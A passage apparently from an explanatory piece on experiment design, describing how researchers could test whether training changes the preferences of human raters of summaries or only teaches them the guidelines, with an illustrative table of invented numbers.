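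Two weeks later, the raters would judge the same pairs again, mixed with new ones. Some of the repeated pairs would be unchanged. In the others, the researchers would reword both summaries and swap their positions but keep the facts the same. Raters who had no view would repeat their choices about half the time. Raters swayed by the wording would repeat their choices more often on the unchanged pairs than on the reworded ones.

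For choices that survive rewording, the groups' answers would show what training had done. With invented numbers, the share choosing the detour might look like this:

| Explanation | Before training | After guidelines on practical consequences | After guidelines on causes and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sharpened raters' own judgement | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Raters learned the guidelines | 60% | 80% | 25% |

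Real results would probably fall in between, and the gap between the two groups would measure how much of the agreement came from the guidelines.

The researchers could then tell everyone to ignore the guidelines and ask again which summary they would rather receive. If the gap disappeared, the raters had been following the guidelines without coming to share their priorities. If it remained, training might have changed what they care about, or they might still be giving the answer they thought their employer wanted. The latter is a real risk, since all six of Google's raters said the highlighting tool was useful, although one of them never used it.

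Watching what raters do would be safer. After the last comparison, the researchers could offer each rater two follow-up articles, one about the buses and one about the council's budget, and record which one the rater opens.
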